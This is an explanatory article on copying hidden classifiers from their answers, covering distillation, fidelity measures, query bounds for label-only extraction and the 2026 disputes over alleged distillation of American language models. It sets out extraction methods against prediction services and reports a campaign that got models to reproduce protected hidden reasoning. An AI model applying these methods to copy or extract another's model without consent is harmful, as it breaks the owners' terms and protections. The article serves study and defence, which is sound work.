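# Copying a hidden classifier from its answers: distillation, active learning and the limits of yes-or-no labels

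## Hidden classifiers, surrogates and how agreement is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail for an email. Most classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples. Training sets the classifier's parameters, the numbers (in a neural network, mostly weights) that determine the class of every input. Owners often keep the parameters secret and let customers use the classifier only over the internet. A customer sends an input, the classifier runs on the owner's machines, and the customer receives an answer.

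Model extraction means building a copy of such a hidden classifier from its answers, without the owner's consent. The hidden classifier is the *target*, also called the victim, oracle or teacher. The copier gathers inputs, records the target's answer to each, and trains a second model, the *surrogate* (also called the substitute or student), to return the same answers. An input together with its answer is a *query*, and the number of queries the copier is allowed is the *query budget*. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that earlier answers can help the copier choose more informative queries and so need fewer of them.

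Queries usually cost money, though not much. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) lists the prices at the time as $0.0001 per online prediction at Amazon and $0.0005 at Microsoft, so 10,000 queries cost $1 and $5 respectively. A method may need fewer queries than its published budget, because the surrogate can stop improving well before the budget runs out. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found authors using the two numbers interchangeably. Most of the experiments in those papers used fewer than 50,000 queries.

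### What comes back from a query

Interfaces differ in how much information they return. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes five kinds of answer. The table shows each kind for one photograph given to an invented three-class classifier.

| Kind of answer | What the copier receives |
|---|---|
| Label only | fox |
| Label and score | fox, 0.844 |
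| Top few scores (here two) | fox 0.844, dog 0.114 |
| All scores | fox 0.844, dog 0.114, cat 0.042 |
| Raw outputs (logits) | fox 4, dog 2, cat 1 |

A network's logits are the numbers it computes just before its last step, the softmax. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive scores that add up to one. An answer that names only the class is a *hard label*. With two classes, a hard label is a yes or a no and carries at most one bit.

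Some services have also returned other kinds of information. A decision tree sorts an input through a series of tests until it reaches an end point, or leaf, and Google and Microsoft reported the exact leaf, according to a list by Chandrasekaran and colleagues. Oliynyk and colleagues also list explanations, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced the label. In general, a copier needs fewer queries when each answer contains more information.

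### Origins and motives

Research on copying a classifier from its labels alone goes back at least to work on spam filters. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked what a spammer could learn about a filter by submitting messages and noting which ones it blocked. Their filters were linear, meaning that each feature of a message, such as the presence of a word, adds its weight to a total, and the filter blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. They trained two such filters on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 features.

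Lowd and Meek wanted to find messages that the filter would let through with few altered words, not to model it perfectly, but they also proved two results about copying. If the features can take any numerical value, a copier can find every weight to any chosen precision, up to a common scale factor, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the features are just present or absent, as words are, even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

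Eleven years later, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) extended the question to commercial prediction services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and at BigML, a smaller provider, and then copied them through the public interface. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits at Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying a decision tree for credit data at BigML took 1,150 queries. Both copies matched their targets on every input tested. These services returned precise scores along with the labels, and the quickest methods relied on the scores. With labels alone, they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

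Their BigML result also shows the most obvious motive for copying, which is theft. Anyone who expects to make more than 1,150 paid predictions with that tree would save money by copying it first. Others want a surrogate to study the target offline. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short description by the American research organisation, compares stolen models to "training ranges" on which an attacker can look for weaknesses before approaching the original. Copying can also help an attacker infer facts about the training records, because some methods of doing so work better with the model's parameters. An outside auditor might train a surrogate to examine a decision system whose owner won't disclose how it works. How useful a surrogate is for any of these purposes depends on what sort of copy it is.

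### Three goals, and one that is out of reach

Jagielski and colleagues sort copies by three goals. Write *f* for the target and *g* for the surrogate.

*Task accuracy* is the share of inputs that a model labels correctly. For the surrogate, it is the probability that g(x) = y, where the input x and its true label y come from the task's distribution. Here the target serves only to train the surrogate and to provide an accuracy to compare it with.

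*Fidelity* is the probability that the surrogate and the target give the same label, g(x) = f(x), for an input x drawn from a stated distribution. It does not depend on whether that label is correct.

*Functional equivalence* requires g(x) = f(x) for every possible input, including inputs that no customer would send. A functionally equivalent surrogate therefore has 100% fidelity on any input distribution.

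Task accuracy and fidelity differ as soon as the target makes mistakes. For example, the target's decision boundary might be a line that separates points of two colours, except for a few points on the wrong side. A faithful surrogate has to leave those points on the wrong side. An accurate one should bend its line around them, but it then disagrees with the target on every point it corrects. Tramèr and colleagues found in their measurements that a copy can predict the true labels better than the original and still match the original poorly. Such a copy may suit a thief who wants a working product, but it is no use to an auditor, who needs to see the target's mistakes.

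A fourth goal, recovering the target's actual weights, is impossible for neural networks even in principle, because different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. A ReLU neuron, for example, computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose such a neuron has input weights 2 and −1, constant 1 and outgoing weight 3. For the input (1, 1), the sum is 2 and the neuron passes on 2 × 3 = 6. If we multiply the input weights and the constant by ten and divide the outgoing weight by ten, the sum is 20 and the neuron passes on 20 × 0.3 = 6. The two versions agree on every input, because scaling the sum by a positive factor scales the neuron's output by the same factor, and the smaller outgoing weight cancels it. Reordering the neurons within a layer also leaves the behaviour unchanged, and a layer of 20 neurons has about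 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orderings. Neurons that never affect the output can also be added or removed without changing the behaviour.

No set of queries can tell these networks apart, so a copier can recover at most some member of the class they form. The same holds in a small way for the linear filters of Lowd and Meek, where multiplying all the weights and the threshold by a positive number leaves every label unchanged. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, repeats the point in its guide to attacks on machine learning and names functional equivalence as the alternative, but it uses the term loosely for a model with similar performance on the task, which is closer to task accuracy. Strict functional equivalence is very demanding, and Jagielski and colleagues proved that just testing for it is NP-hard, even when the weights of both networks are known.

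### Counting agreement

In practice, researchers estimate agreement by running both models on a sample of inputs and counting the matches. Even if two models agree on all 10,000 randomly drawn inputs, the usual 95% confidence bound allows a true disagreement rate of up to about 0.03% on that distribution, and it gives no assurance about any other. Interpreting the measured agreement is a larger problem, as two small examples show.

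Suppose a target and its surrogate each sort the same 1,000 inputs into two classes and mislabel 100 of them, giving both a task accuracy of 90%. If they err on entirely different inputs, they disagree on 200 and agree on 800. If they err on the same 100, they agree on all 1,000, because with only two classes, two wrong labels for the same input must match. In general, if they share *k* errors, they agree on 800 + 2*k* inputs. The surrogate's fidelity can therefore be anywhere from 80% to 100%, even though the two accuracies are equal.

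The formula also shows that two models with independent errors would share about 10 of them by chance and agree on 820 inputs. In this example, a surrogate with 90% fidelity reproduces only half of the target's mistakes. *HODA* (2021), a paper on detecting extraction, reports a similar pattern in real surrogates, which agreed with their targets far more often on inputs that the target had labelled correctly than on those it had got wrong.

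An experiment by Jagielski and colleagues gives an idea of how much two models agree without copying. Their target was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and they compared models on the five classes each ranked highest. A network trained on the 1.3 million public ImageNet images with their original labels, and no queries to the target, reached 95.1% agreement with it. The same network trained on the target's answers for those images reached 96.2%. Most of the agreement came from two competent models doing the same task, and copying added only about one point, so a fidelity figure means little without such a baseline.

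The other example concerns rare classes. Suppose a target labels 1% of inputs "yes", as a fraud detector might, so it returns 100 yeses and 9,900 noes on 10,000 inputs. A surrogate that always returns "no" matches it on 9,900 inputs, a fidelity of 99%, and can be built without sending any queries. Another surrogate has learned to find 80 of the 100 yeses but also wrongly labels 80 other inputs "yes". It disagrees with the target on 20 + 80 = 100 inputs, so its fidelity is also 99%.

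Reporting fidelity for each class distinguishes the two surrogates. The constant surrogate matches none of the target's yeses and all of its noes, while the other matches 80% of the yeses and 99.2% of the noes. Changing the test distribution also distinguishes them. On a test set with equal numbers of yeses and noes, the constant surrogate would score 50% and the other about 90%. These scores are no more correct than the original 99%, but they measure agreement on a different distribution, so a fidelity score can't be interpreted without knowing which distribution was used.

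Tramèr and colleagues found that a copy's measured agreement with its target can depend heavily on the test inputs. They tested every copy on held-out data resembling the training set and on inputs spread uniformly over the whole input space. One copied decision tree for spam matched its target on 100% of the uniform inputs but only 87.2% of the realistic ones. For a tree built on a survey about steak, the copy matched on 86.4% of the uniform inputs and 92.5% of the realistic ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, warns that a copy can have high fidelity on natural data and still miss whole branches of a tree. It recommends adding uniform samples before claiming to have recovered a model's function. This is sound advice as long as the test on natural data is kept, since the uniform test alone would have missed the spam tree's errors.

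Even a well-chosen average reveals little about individual cases. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, copied a classifier of chest X-rays, then made thousands of variants of the surrogate by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units. The variants matched the target on about 96% of the images. Yet for between 30% and 74% of the images, depending on the setting, at least one variant gave a different label from the original surrogate. These percentages are high partly because, with thousands of variants, one differing label is enough to count an image. No single variant differed from the surrogate on more than about 4.4% of images, which is the figure to compare with fidelity. Still, the labels of many patients depended on which near-identical copy was used. In similar tests on census data, variants also differed in the gap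 between Black and white people's rates of positive predictions, which would matter to an auditor.

Oliynyk and colleagues surveyed 47 papers and found that none of three measures (task accuracy, fidelity and a measure that concerns attacks on the target) appeared in all of them. Accuracy was the most common, but they note that it is meaningful only alongside the target's own accuracy. They recommend reporting both accuracy and fidelity on an unaltered test set. *SoK* goes further and recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries, to show how much each additional answer adds.

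## Training one model on another's answers

The usual way to build a surrogate is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The copier doesn't need labeled inputs, because the target's answers replace the correct labels used in ordinary training. The procedure uses only the target's outputs, so the surrogate can have a different internal design and be much smaller.

### The loss

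Training needs a number that measures how far the surrogate's output is from the recorded one. This number is the loss, and for classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy. If the target gives class *i* the score p<sub>i</sub> and the surrogate gives it q<sub>i</sub>, the loss on that input is

H(p, q) = −Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> ln q<sub>i</sub>

where the sum runs over all the classes. For any given p, the loss is smallest when q equals p. Training adjusts the surrogate's parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss on a few of the recorded inputs.

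The same formula works for hard labels. A label counts as a score of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for every other, so the sum reduces to −ln q for the chosen class. Training then pushes q towards 1, even if the target gave that class a much lower score. Researchers call recorded scores *soft targets* and recorded labels *hard targets*. Here, "target" means a value for the surrogate to match, not the hidden model.

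### Temperature

An accurate network often gives nearly all its probability to one class, so even its scores look much like a hard label. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) illustrates this with handwritten digits. A network might give one image of a 2 a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> of being a 3 and 10<sup>−9</sup> of being a 7, and reverse these for another 2. These probabilities reflect which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but they are so close to zero that they hardly affect the cross-entropy.

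Their solution was to divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

q<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>/T)

Here z<sub>i</sub> is the logit of class *i*. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher T gives more even scores. For example, with logits 2, 1 and −1 at T = 1, the powers of *e* are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, and we divide each by their sum, 10.48. At T = 4, the logits become 0.5, 0.25 and −0.25, the powers are 1.65, 1.28 and 0.78, and their sum is 3.71.

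| | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Score at T = 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Score at T = 4 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The order of the classes stays the same, but the third class now has a score large enough to matter in the loss. Both models use the same high temperature during training, and the surrogate runs at T = 1 afterwards.

A copier who receives a score for every class can apply the temperature later. Raising each score to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one gives exactly what the target's softmax would have produced at temperature T. This works only if the service reports enough digits, because a score rounded to zero stays at zero.

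When the true labels are available, Hinton and colleagues add a second cross-entropy term for them, computed at T = 1 and given a much lower weight. A small model usually can't match the soft targets exactly, and they found it helps if its errors lean towards the correct answer. They also multiply the soft-target term by T<sup>2</sup>, because its gradients shrink in proportion to 1/T<sup>2</sup>.

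At high temperatures, the method turns into something simpler. The gradient of the loss with respect to one of the surrogate's logits gives the direction and size of the change that a training step makes to it. For distillation this gradient is (q<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>)/T, with both sets of scores computed at temperature T. If T is large compared with the logits, exp(z/T) is approximately 1 + z/T. Suppose also that each model's logits average zero on every input. With N classes and target logits v<sub>i</sub>, the gradient is then approximately

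(z<sub>i</sub> − v<sub>i</sub>) / (N T<sup>2</sup>)

Apart from the constant factor, this is the gradient of half the squared difference between the two logits. So at a high temperature, distillation amounts to matching the target's logits.

Suppose an untrained surrogate gives all three classes in the table's example a logit of 0, and so a score of 0.33. The target's second logit is 1, above its average logit of 2/3, so a surrogate that matched raw outputs would have to raise its own second logit relative to the others. At T = 1, the target's score for that class is 0.26, less than 0.33, so the first training step lowers the surrogate's second logit. At T = 4, the target's score is 0.35, so the first step raises it.

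Matching raw outputs closely is not always best. The target's training hardly constrains its very negative logits, so they may be mostly noise, but they may also contain useful information. Hinton and colleagues treated this as an empirical question. When their small network had at least 300 units in each of its two hidden layers, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, which suggests that a very small model learns better when a lower temperature lets it ignore some of the detail.

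### What a yes or no leaves out

All of this requires scores. Suppose a two-class classifier answers "yes" whenever its score for yes exceeds 0.5. It answers "yes" both to an input that scores 0.51 and to one that scores 0.99, but the difference between the yes logit and the no logit is 0.04 for the first and 4.6 for the second. A small change to the first input could easily turn the answer into a no, while the second would probably need a much larger change.

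A surrogate trained on the scores learns to put the first input almost on its decision boundary. With labels, the loss is −ln q for both inputs, and training pushes both scores towards 1. For the borderline input, this can move the surrogate's boundary well past the target's, into a region where the target answers "no". Only other queries in that region can correct the mistake. The surrogate also loses the ranking among the "yes" answers, which would show which decisions were close. Raising the temperature can't restore the lost information, because the two recorded answers are identical.

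### From compressing models to copying them

The idea of distillation predates the name. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one neural network to predict the internal states of another. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published a method they called model compression. They started with an ensemble, a group of models whose combined predictions are more accurate than those of any one member but slow to compute. They used it to label a large amount of artificial data, then trained a single small network to match the ensemble's logits. Matching logits is distillation at a very high temperature, as the calculation above shows.

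Hinton and colleagues had the same purpose and tested their version on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's soft targets at T = 20, it made 74. In a speech test, ten networks together classified 61.1% of short stretches of sound correctly, compared with 58.9% for one network of the same design. A single network distilled from the ten reached 60.8%, keeping more than 80% of the gain.

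The thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) already used "distillation" for any transfer of knowledge from a cumbersome model to a convenient one. This broad sense is now common, and it includes training a language model on text that another model wrote. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford made Alpaca by training a model from Meta on 52,000 examples, which they had generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. Later that year, a team led by Arnav Gudibande and Eric Wallace found that such models copied ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy.

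Results improved when the text contained worked reasoning. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained a base model on a few tens of thousands of examples distilled from OpenAI's o1, a model built to reason at length, and the trained model did well on hard mathematics problems. The researchers also noted that developers often used distillation without disclosing it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, along with six smaller models distilled from it.

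### Why soft targets help

Hinton and colleagues attributed most of the benefit to information about how similar the classes are. A classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but still a probability many times higher than that of being a carrot. These ratios show how the target generalises, and a label doesn't include them.

In their most striking experiment, they removed every image of a 3 from the small network's training data, so everything it learned about 3s came from the large network's scores on images of other digits. At first it got 133 of the 1,010 test 3s wrong, mainly because a constant added to its logit for 3 was too low. When they raised that constant, it made only 14 errors on 3s. They chose the size of the correction using the test set itself, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but the result would be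 hard to explain if the small scores contained no information about 3s.

Soft targets may also help by making training steadier. Suppose that 70% of the pictures resembling a certain blurry photograph show foxes and 30% show dogs. If the small model gives "fox" a probability of q, the gradient for the fox logit is q − 1 when the human label is "fox" and q when it is "dog", which averages to q − 0.7. A soft target of 0.7 gives q − 0.7 every time. Hinton and colleagues concluded that a small model can therefore often be trained on much less data and with a higher learning rate.

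This argument does not carry over directly to a copier who sees only labels. A deterministic target returns "fox" for the blurry photograph every time. The signal is steady, but it always pushes the surrogate's score towards 1, and repeating the query never reveals the 0.7.

A more sceptical explanation is that soft targets mainly act as regularisation, meaning that they keep the model from fitting its training examples too closely. Label smoothing, a simple form of regularisation, takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it equally over all the classes. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) points out that this is equivalent to distilling from a teacher that gives every class the same score on every input. Those scores contain no information about which classes are similar, so any benefit from them must come from something else.

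Regularisation may explain part of the improvement from 146 errors to 74, because the small network that made 146 errors had none. The experiment with the missing 3s separates the explanations better. A uniform teacher would give every image the same small score for 3, which can't teach a network what a 3 looks like, so regularisation can't explain that result.

If similarity is the main source of the benefit, very confident targets should help the copier little. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) likewise concludes that when the teacher is too accurate and too confident, its soft targets start to look like hard ones and distillation becomes pointless. A higher temperature can counteract this if the copier has precise scores. For language models, researchers now ask what the teacher's text, rather than its scores, adds beyond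 its final answer.

### Why a page of text teaches more than a label

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. Each token it writes is therefore like a hard label for a separate classification problem, in which the input is all the text before it. A single query that returns a page of about 500 tokens gives a copier about 500 labelled examples.

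Each of these labels can also contain more information. A yes or no carries at most one bit, while a choice among 100,000 tokens can carry up to 16.6 bits. The actual amount is much lower because much of any text is predictable. But even at an average of one bit per token, a 500-token page carries 500 bits. Language models also usually pick tokens partly at random, favoring those with higher scores, so repeated answers to one question gradually reveal the scores.

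Text can also contain intermediate steps. If a copier records only the final answer to a mathematics problem, many methods fit it, some of them wrong. A written solution shows a method that the student model can learn to follow on other problems. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) note in *Compress-Distill* that long reasoning texts increase the compute needed for training and teach the student to write long answers, which take more compute to generate. They studied whether compressing the reasoning before distillation gives a better balance.

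Some developers keep the full reasoning hidden and show customers a summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes an internal study of how much a student model gains from the hidden reasoning. Every training run started from the same student model. Some runs used only what a customer normally sees (final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools), and others also used the teacher's exact reasoning. The tasks involved programming and defensive cybersecurity.

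OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that students trained on the exact reasoning usually outperformed those trained on the visible material after the first round of training. After further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through rewards, the students trained on the reasoning did better only at the largest computing budget tested and worse at smaller ones. OpenAI concluded that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills, but its results show that visible answers alone can be very useful to a copier.

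### Consent and access

Distilling one's own model and extracting someone else's use the same training step and loss function, and may produce the same surrogate. They differ in whether the target's owner agreed and in what the copier can observe.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate method that leading AI companies routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI reserves the term *adversarial distillation* for unauthorised and systematic use of a model's outputs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says this often breaks the developer's terms of use or licence. The Stanford team limited Alpaca to research use because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models.

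An owner also has better access. Hinton and colleagues could read their large network's logits, choose any temperature and label as many inputs as they liked. Someone extracting a model gets only the answers the interface returns. But consent and access don't always go together. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download it and read all its scores, but the licence determines what they may do with the outputs. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used several other models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to generate early training data for its model Inkling.

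### The disputes of 2026

In 2026 American developers and government agencies repeatedly accused Chinese companies of distilling language models without permission. On 23 February, Anthropic reported that three of these companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main aims, in Anthropic's account |
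|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against set criteria, politically safe versions of sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

The grading requests, in which Claude judged another answer, come closest to copying a classifier, since its judgements could serve as rewards in training. In general, though, the alleged aim was to make more capable models. Someone with that aim wants accuracy on tasks and has little use for a close copy of Claude that repeats its mistakes.

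Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three companies with "high confidence", based on internet addresses, request metadata and, for MiniMax, a match with the company's public product plans. It described this evidence but did not publish the underlying records. Even if the attribution is right, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the exchanges improved the resulting models.

The White House made a similar accusation in a memorandum of 23 April, which CNAS (2026), a Washington research organisation, cites as a first step by the government. In July the dispute shifted to Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the American claims, and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

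Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest accusation on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. They also alleged that Moonshot had used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

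Some of the dates in the advisory don't fit together. It says DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. These include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but the advisory doesn't distinguish between versions. The error doesn't refute the wider accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the details.

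OpenAI followed on 30 September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about attempts to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. The operators got models to reproduce protected reasoning in a form they could read. The activity started at a low level in early July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. This is about a thousandth of the number of exchanges Anthropic reported, although the reasoning in each answer could be more useful to a copier. OpenAI did not reveal how many of the attempts succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

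OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot but was unsure whether one group was responsible for all of it. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company gave no technical evidence for the link and said it was withholding further information for security reasons.

The accused companies have said little in public. Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's questions about the September advisory, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

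China's Commerce Ministry replied the day after the advisory. A spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson added that some American firms had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry also complained that security agencies were intervening in ordinary commerce on behalf of private interests, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

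Both governments accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, so the ministry's point that it is legitimate doesn't answer the charge that companies broke the terms of the services they used. The charge of double standards is harder to dismiss because, as Tom's Hardware observes, OpenAI and Anthropic can themselves be accused of training on pirated books and web articles without permission. But the comparison with American use of Chinese models depends on the licences, since training on a model's outputs is not extraction if its developer allows it.

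## How much one answer reveals

The number of queries a copier needs depends mostly on what each answer contains. Logistic regression is the clearest example, because a copier can solve for its parameters with school algebra. A logistic regression on d features x has d weights w and a constant β. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds the constant, which gives the weighted sum w·x + β. The sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>) then turns this sum into a score between 0 and 1. The label is "yes" when the score is at least 0.5, which happens exactly when the weighted sum is at least zero.

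### Solving for the weights from scores

The sigmoid has an inverse. If the score is s, the weighted sum was ln(s/(1 − s)), so every query gives the copier an equation:

w·x + β = ln(s/(1 − s))

The copier knows x and s, so the equation is linear in the only unknowns, the d weights and the constant. Determining them takes d + 1 equations, none of which follows from the others. Suppose a target has two features, weights 2 and −1, and constant 0.5.

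| Input | Score returned | ln(s/(1 − s)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w<sub>1</sub> + β = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w<sub>2</sub> + β = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the others gives w<sub>1</sub> = 2 and w<sub>2</sub> = −1, and the copy is complete after three queries.

Tramèr and colleagues did this for six two-class data sets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which at Google's prices would have cost less than ten cents. Every copy matched its target's label on every test input, and the scores differed by less than 10<sup>−9</sup>. The copier doesn't need earlier answers to choose later inputs, so it can send them all in one batch. The number of queries doesn't depend on how many records the owner used for training.

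With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, and the copier solves them numerically, by distillation. The loss for these models has a single lowest point, and a five-class model with 530 parameters took 530 queries to copy perfectly. A neural network's loss can have several low points, and the search may stop at the wrong one. For a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters, the copy agreed with the original on 98.7% of test inputs after 2,225 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125.

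Decision trees need a different method, because every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same score. A copier can use the score to identify the leaf, then change one feature at a time until the score changes, which locates the test that separates two leaves. The method can confuse two leaves that have the same score.

### Counting what labels can distinguish

If the target returns only a yes or a no, there is nothing to invert, but we can still work out the minimum number of answers a copier needs by counting. After q queries, it holds one of 2<sup>q</sup> possible strings of answers. This holds even if it chooses each query based on earlier answers, since the same answers lead it to the same next query. It can therefore finish with at most 2<sup>q</sup> different surrogates.

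Now suppose the copier must come within some allowed error of the target, whichever member of a family of models the target is. Its possible surrogates must then cover the whole family, so that every model in it lies within the allowed error of at least one of them. If N is the smallest number of models that can do this, then 2<sup>q</sup> ≥ N, or

q ≥ log<sub>2</sub> N

An experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues shows how close a real copier can come to this bound. Using only labels, they copied linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin (logistic regressions with no constant). The largest had 64 features, the pixels of small images of handwritten digits. Rescaling the weights doesn't change any label, so they scaled every weight vector to length 1, which makes each classifier a point on the surface of a sphere. They stopped when the *geometric error*, the straight-line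 distance between the target's point and the surrogate's, fell to 0.0001.

With two features, the sphere is a circle with a circumference of 2π. One surrogate covers all the targets within 0.0001 on either side, an arc 0.0002 long. Covering the circle takes 2π/0.0002, or about 31,416, of these arcs. Since log<sub>2</sub> 31,416 is about 14.9, the copier needs at least 15 labels.

Each further feature adds a dimension to the surface and multiplies the number of patches by roughly 10,000, which adds log<sub>2</sub> 10,000 = 13.29 labels. The surface of a sphere in 64 dimensions has 63 dimensions, which gives

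63 × 13.29 ≈ 837

A more careful comparison of the sphere's surface area with the area of one patch gives about 20 × 10,000<sup>63</sup> patches. The factor of 20 adds 4.3 bits, for a total of about 841.4. A copier that sees only labels therefore needs at least 842 of them to guarantee this precision.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 900 labels, about 7% more than the minimum, using an algorithm that chose each query to shrink the set of classifiers still consistent with the answers. At Amazon's price, those queries would cost nine cents. If the target's direction is equally likely to be any point on the sphere, a copier with only 800 labels succeeds with a probability of at most 2<sup>800 − 841.4</sup>, less than one in a trillion, even if it guesses.

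If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the two classifiers disagree on a share of them equal to the angle between their weight vectors divided by π. With an error of 0.0001, that is about one input in 31,000. With exact scores, though, 64 queries would have recovered the same classifier completely.

The bound treats every answer as a full bit, but an answer carries a full bit only when yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If the copier expects a yes with probability p, the answer carries on average

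−p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

bits. For a fraud detector that flags 1% of inputs, a query on an ordinary transaction carries about 0.08 bits, so 100 of them teach less than nine well-chosen questions could. Cleverness doesn't always help. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) recalls an earlier result about linear classifiers that answer "yes" on only a share p of the points on a sphere. When the copier must pick its queries from random points on that sphere, only a share p of its early queries can be expected to get a yes, whatever its strategy.

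### What labels can never reveal

Some properties of the target stay hidden however many labels the copier collects. Suppose two logistic regressions are identical except that the second has all its weights and its constant multiplied by ten. An input with a weighted sum of 0.5 gets a score of 0.62 from the first and 0.993 from the second, but both answer "yes". They agree on every other input too, because multiplying a sum by ten can't change its sign, so a copier can't tell them apart from labels alone. The same applies to a network with many classes if we multiply all its logits by the same positive number.

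Labels also can't show where the owner set the threshold. Suppose a bank approves loans only when the score is at least 0.8, which requires a weighted sum of at least ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. A second bank uses the same weights, subtracts 1.386 from the constant and approves at 0.5. Both banks make the same decision on every applicant, although their scores differ.

A surrogate trained on labels produces scores, but their size comes from its own training. If some setting of the weights reproduces every recorded label, making those weights larger lowers the cross-entropy further, so the surrogate's confidence depends on when training stops or how strongly regularisation limits the weights. Its scores therefore can't be used to recover the target's probabilities, unless the target picks its labels at random according to its own scores, as language models do. Without those probabilities, a copier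 can't check, for example, whether the target's 90% predictions are right nine times in ten.

### Rounded scores

The counting argument also applies to rounded scores, which fall between labels and exact scores. If each answer can take k different values, then q answers distinguish at most k<sup>q</sup> models, and the minimum number of queries becomes log<sub>2</sub> N divided by log<sub>2</sub> k. A score rounded to two decimals takes one of 101 values and carries at most 6.7 bits, which reduces the minimum for the 64-feature classifier from 842 queries to 127. An answer of "yes", "no" or "needs review" carries at most 1.58 bits, which gives a minimum of 531.

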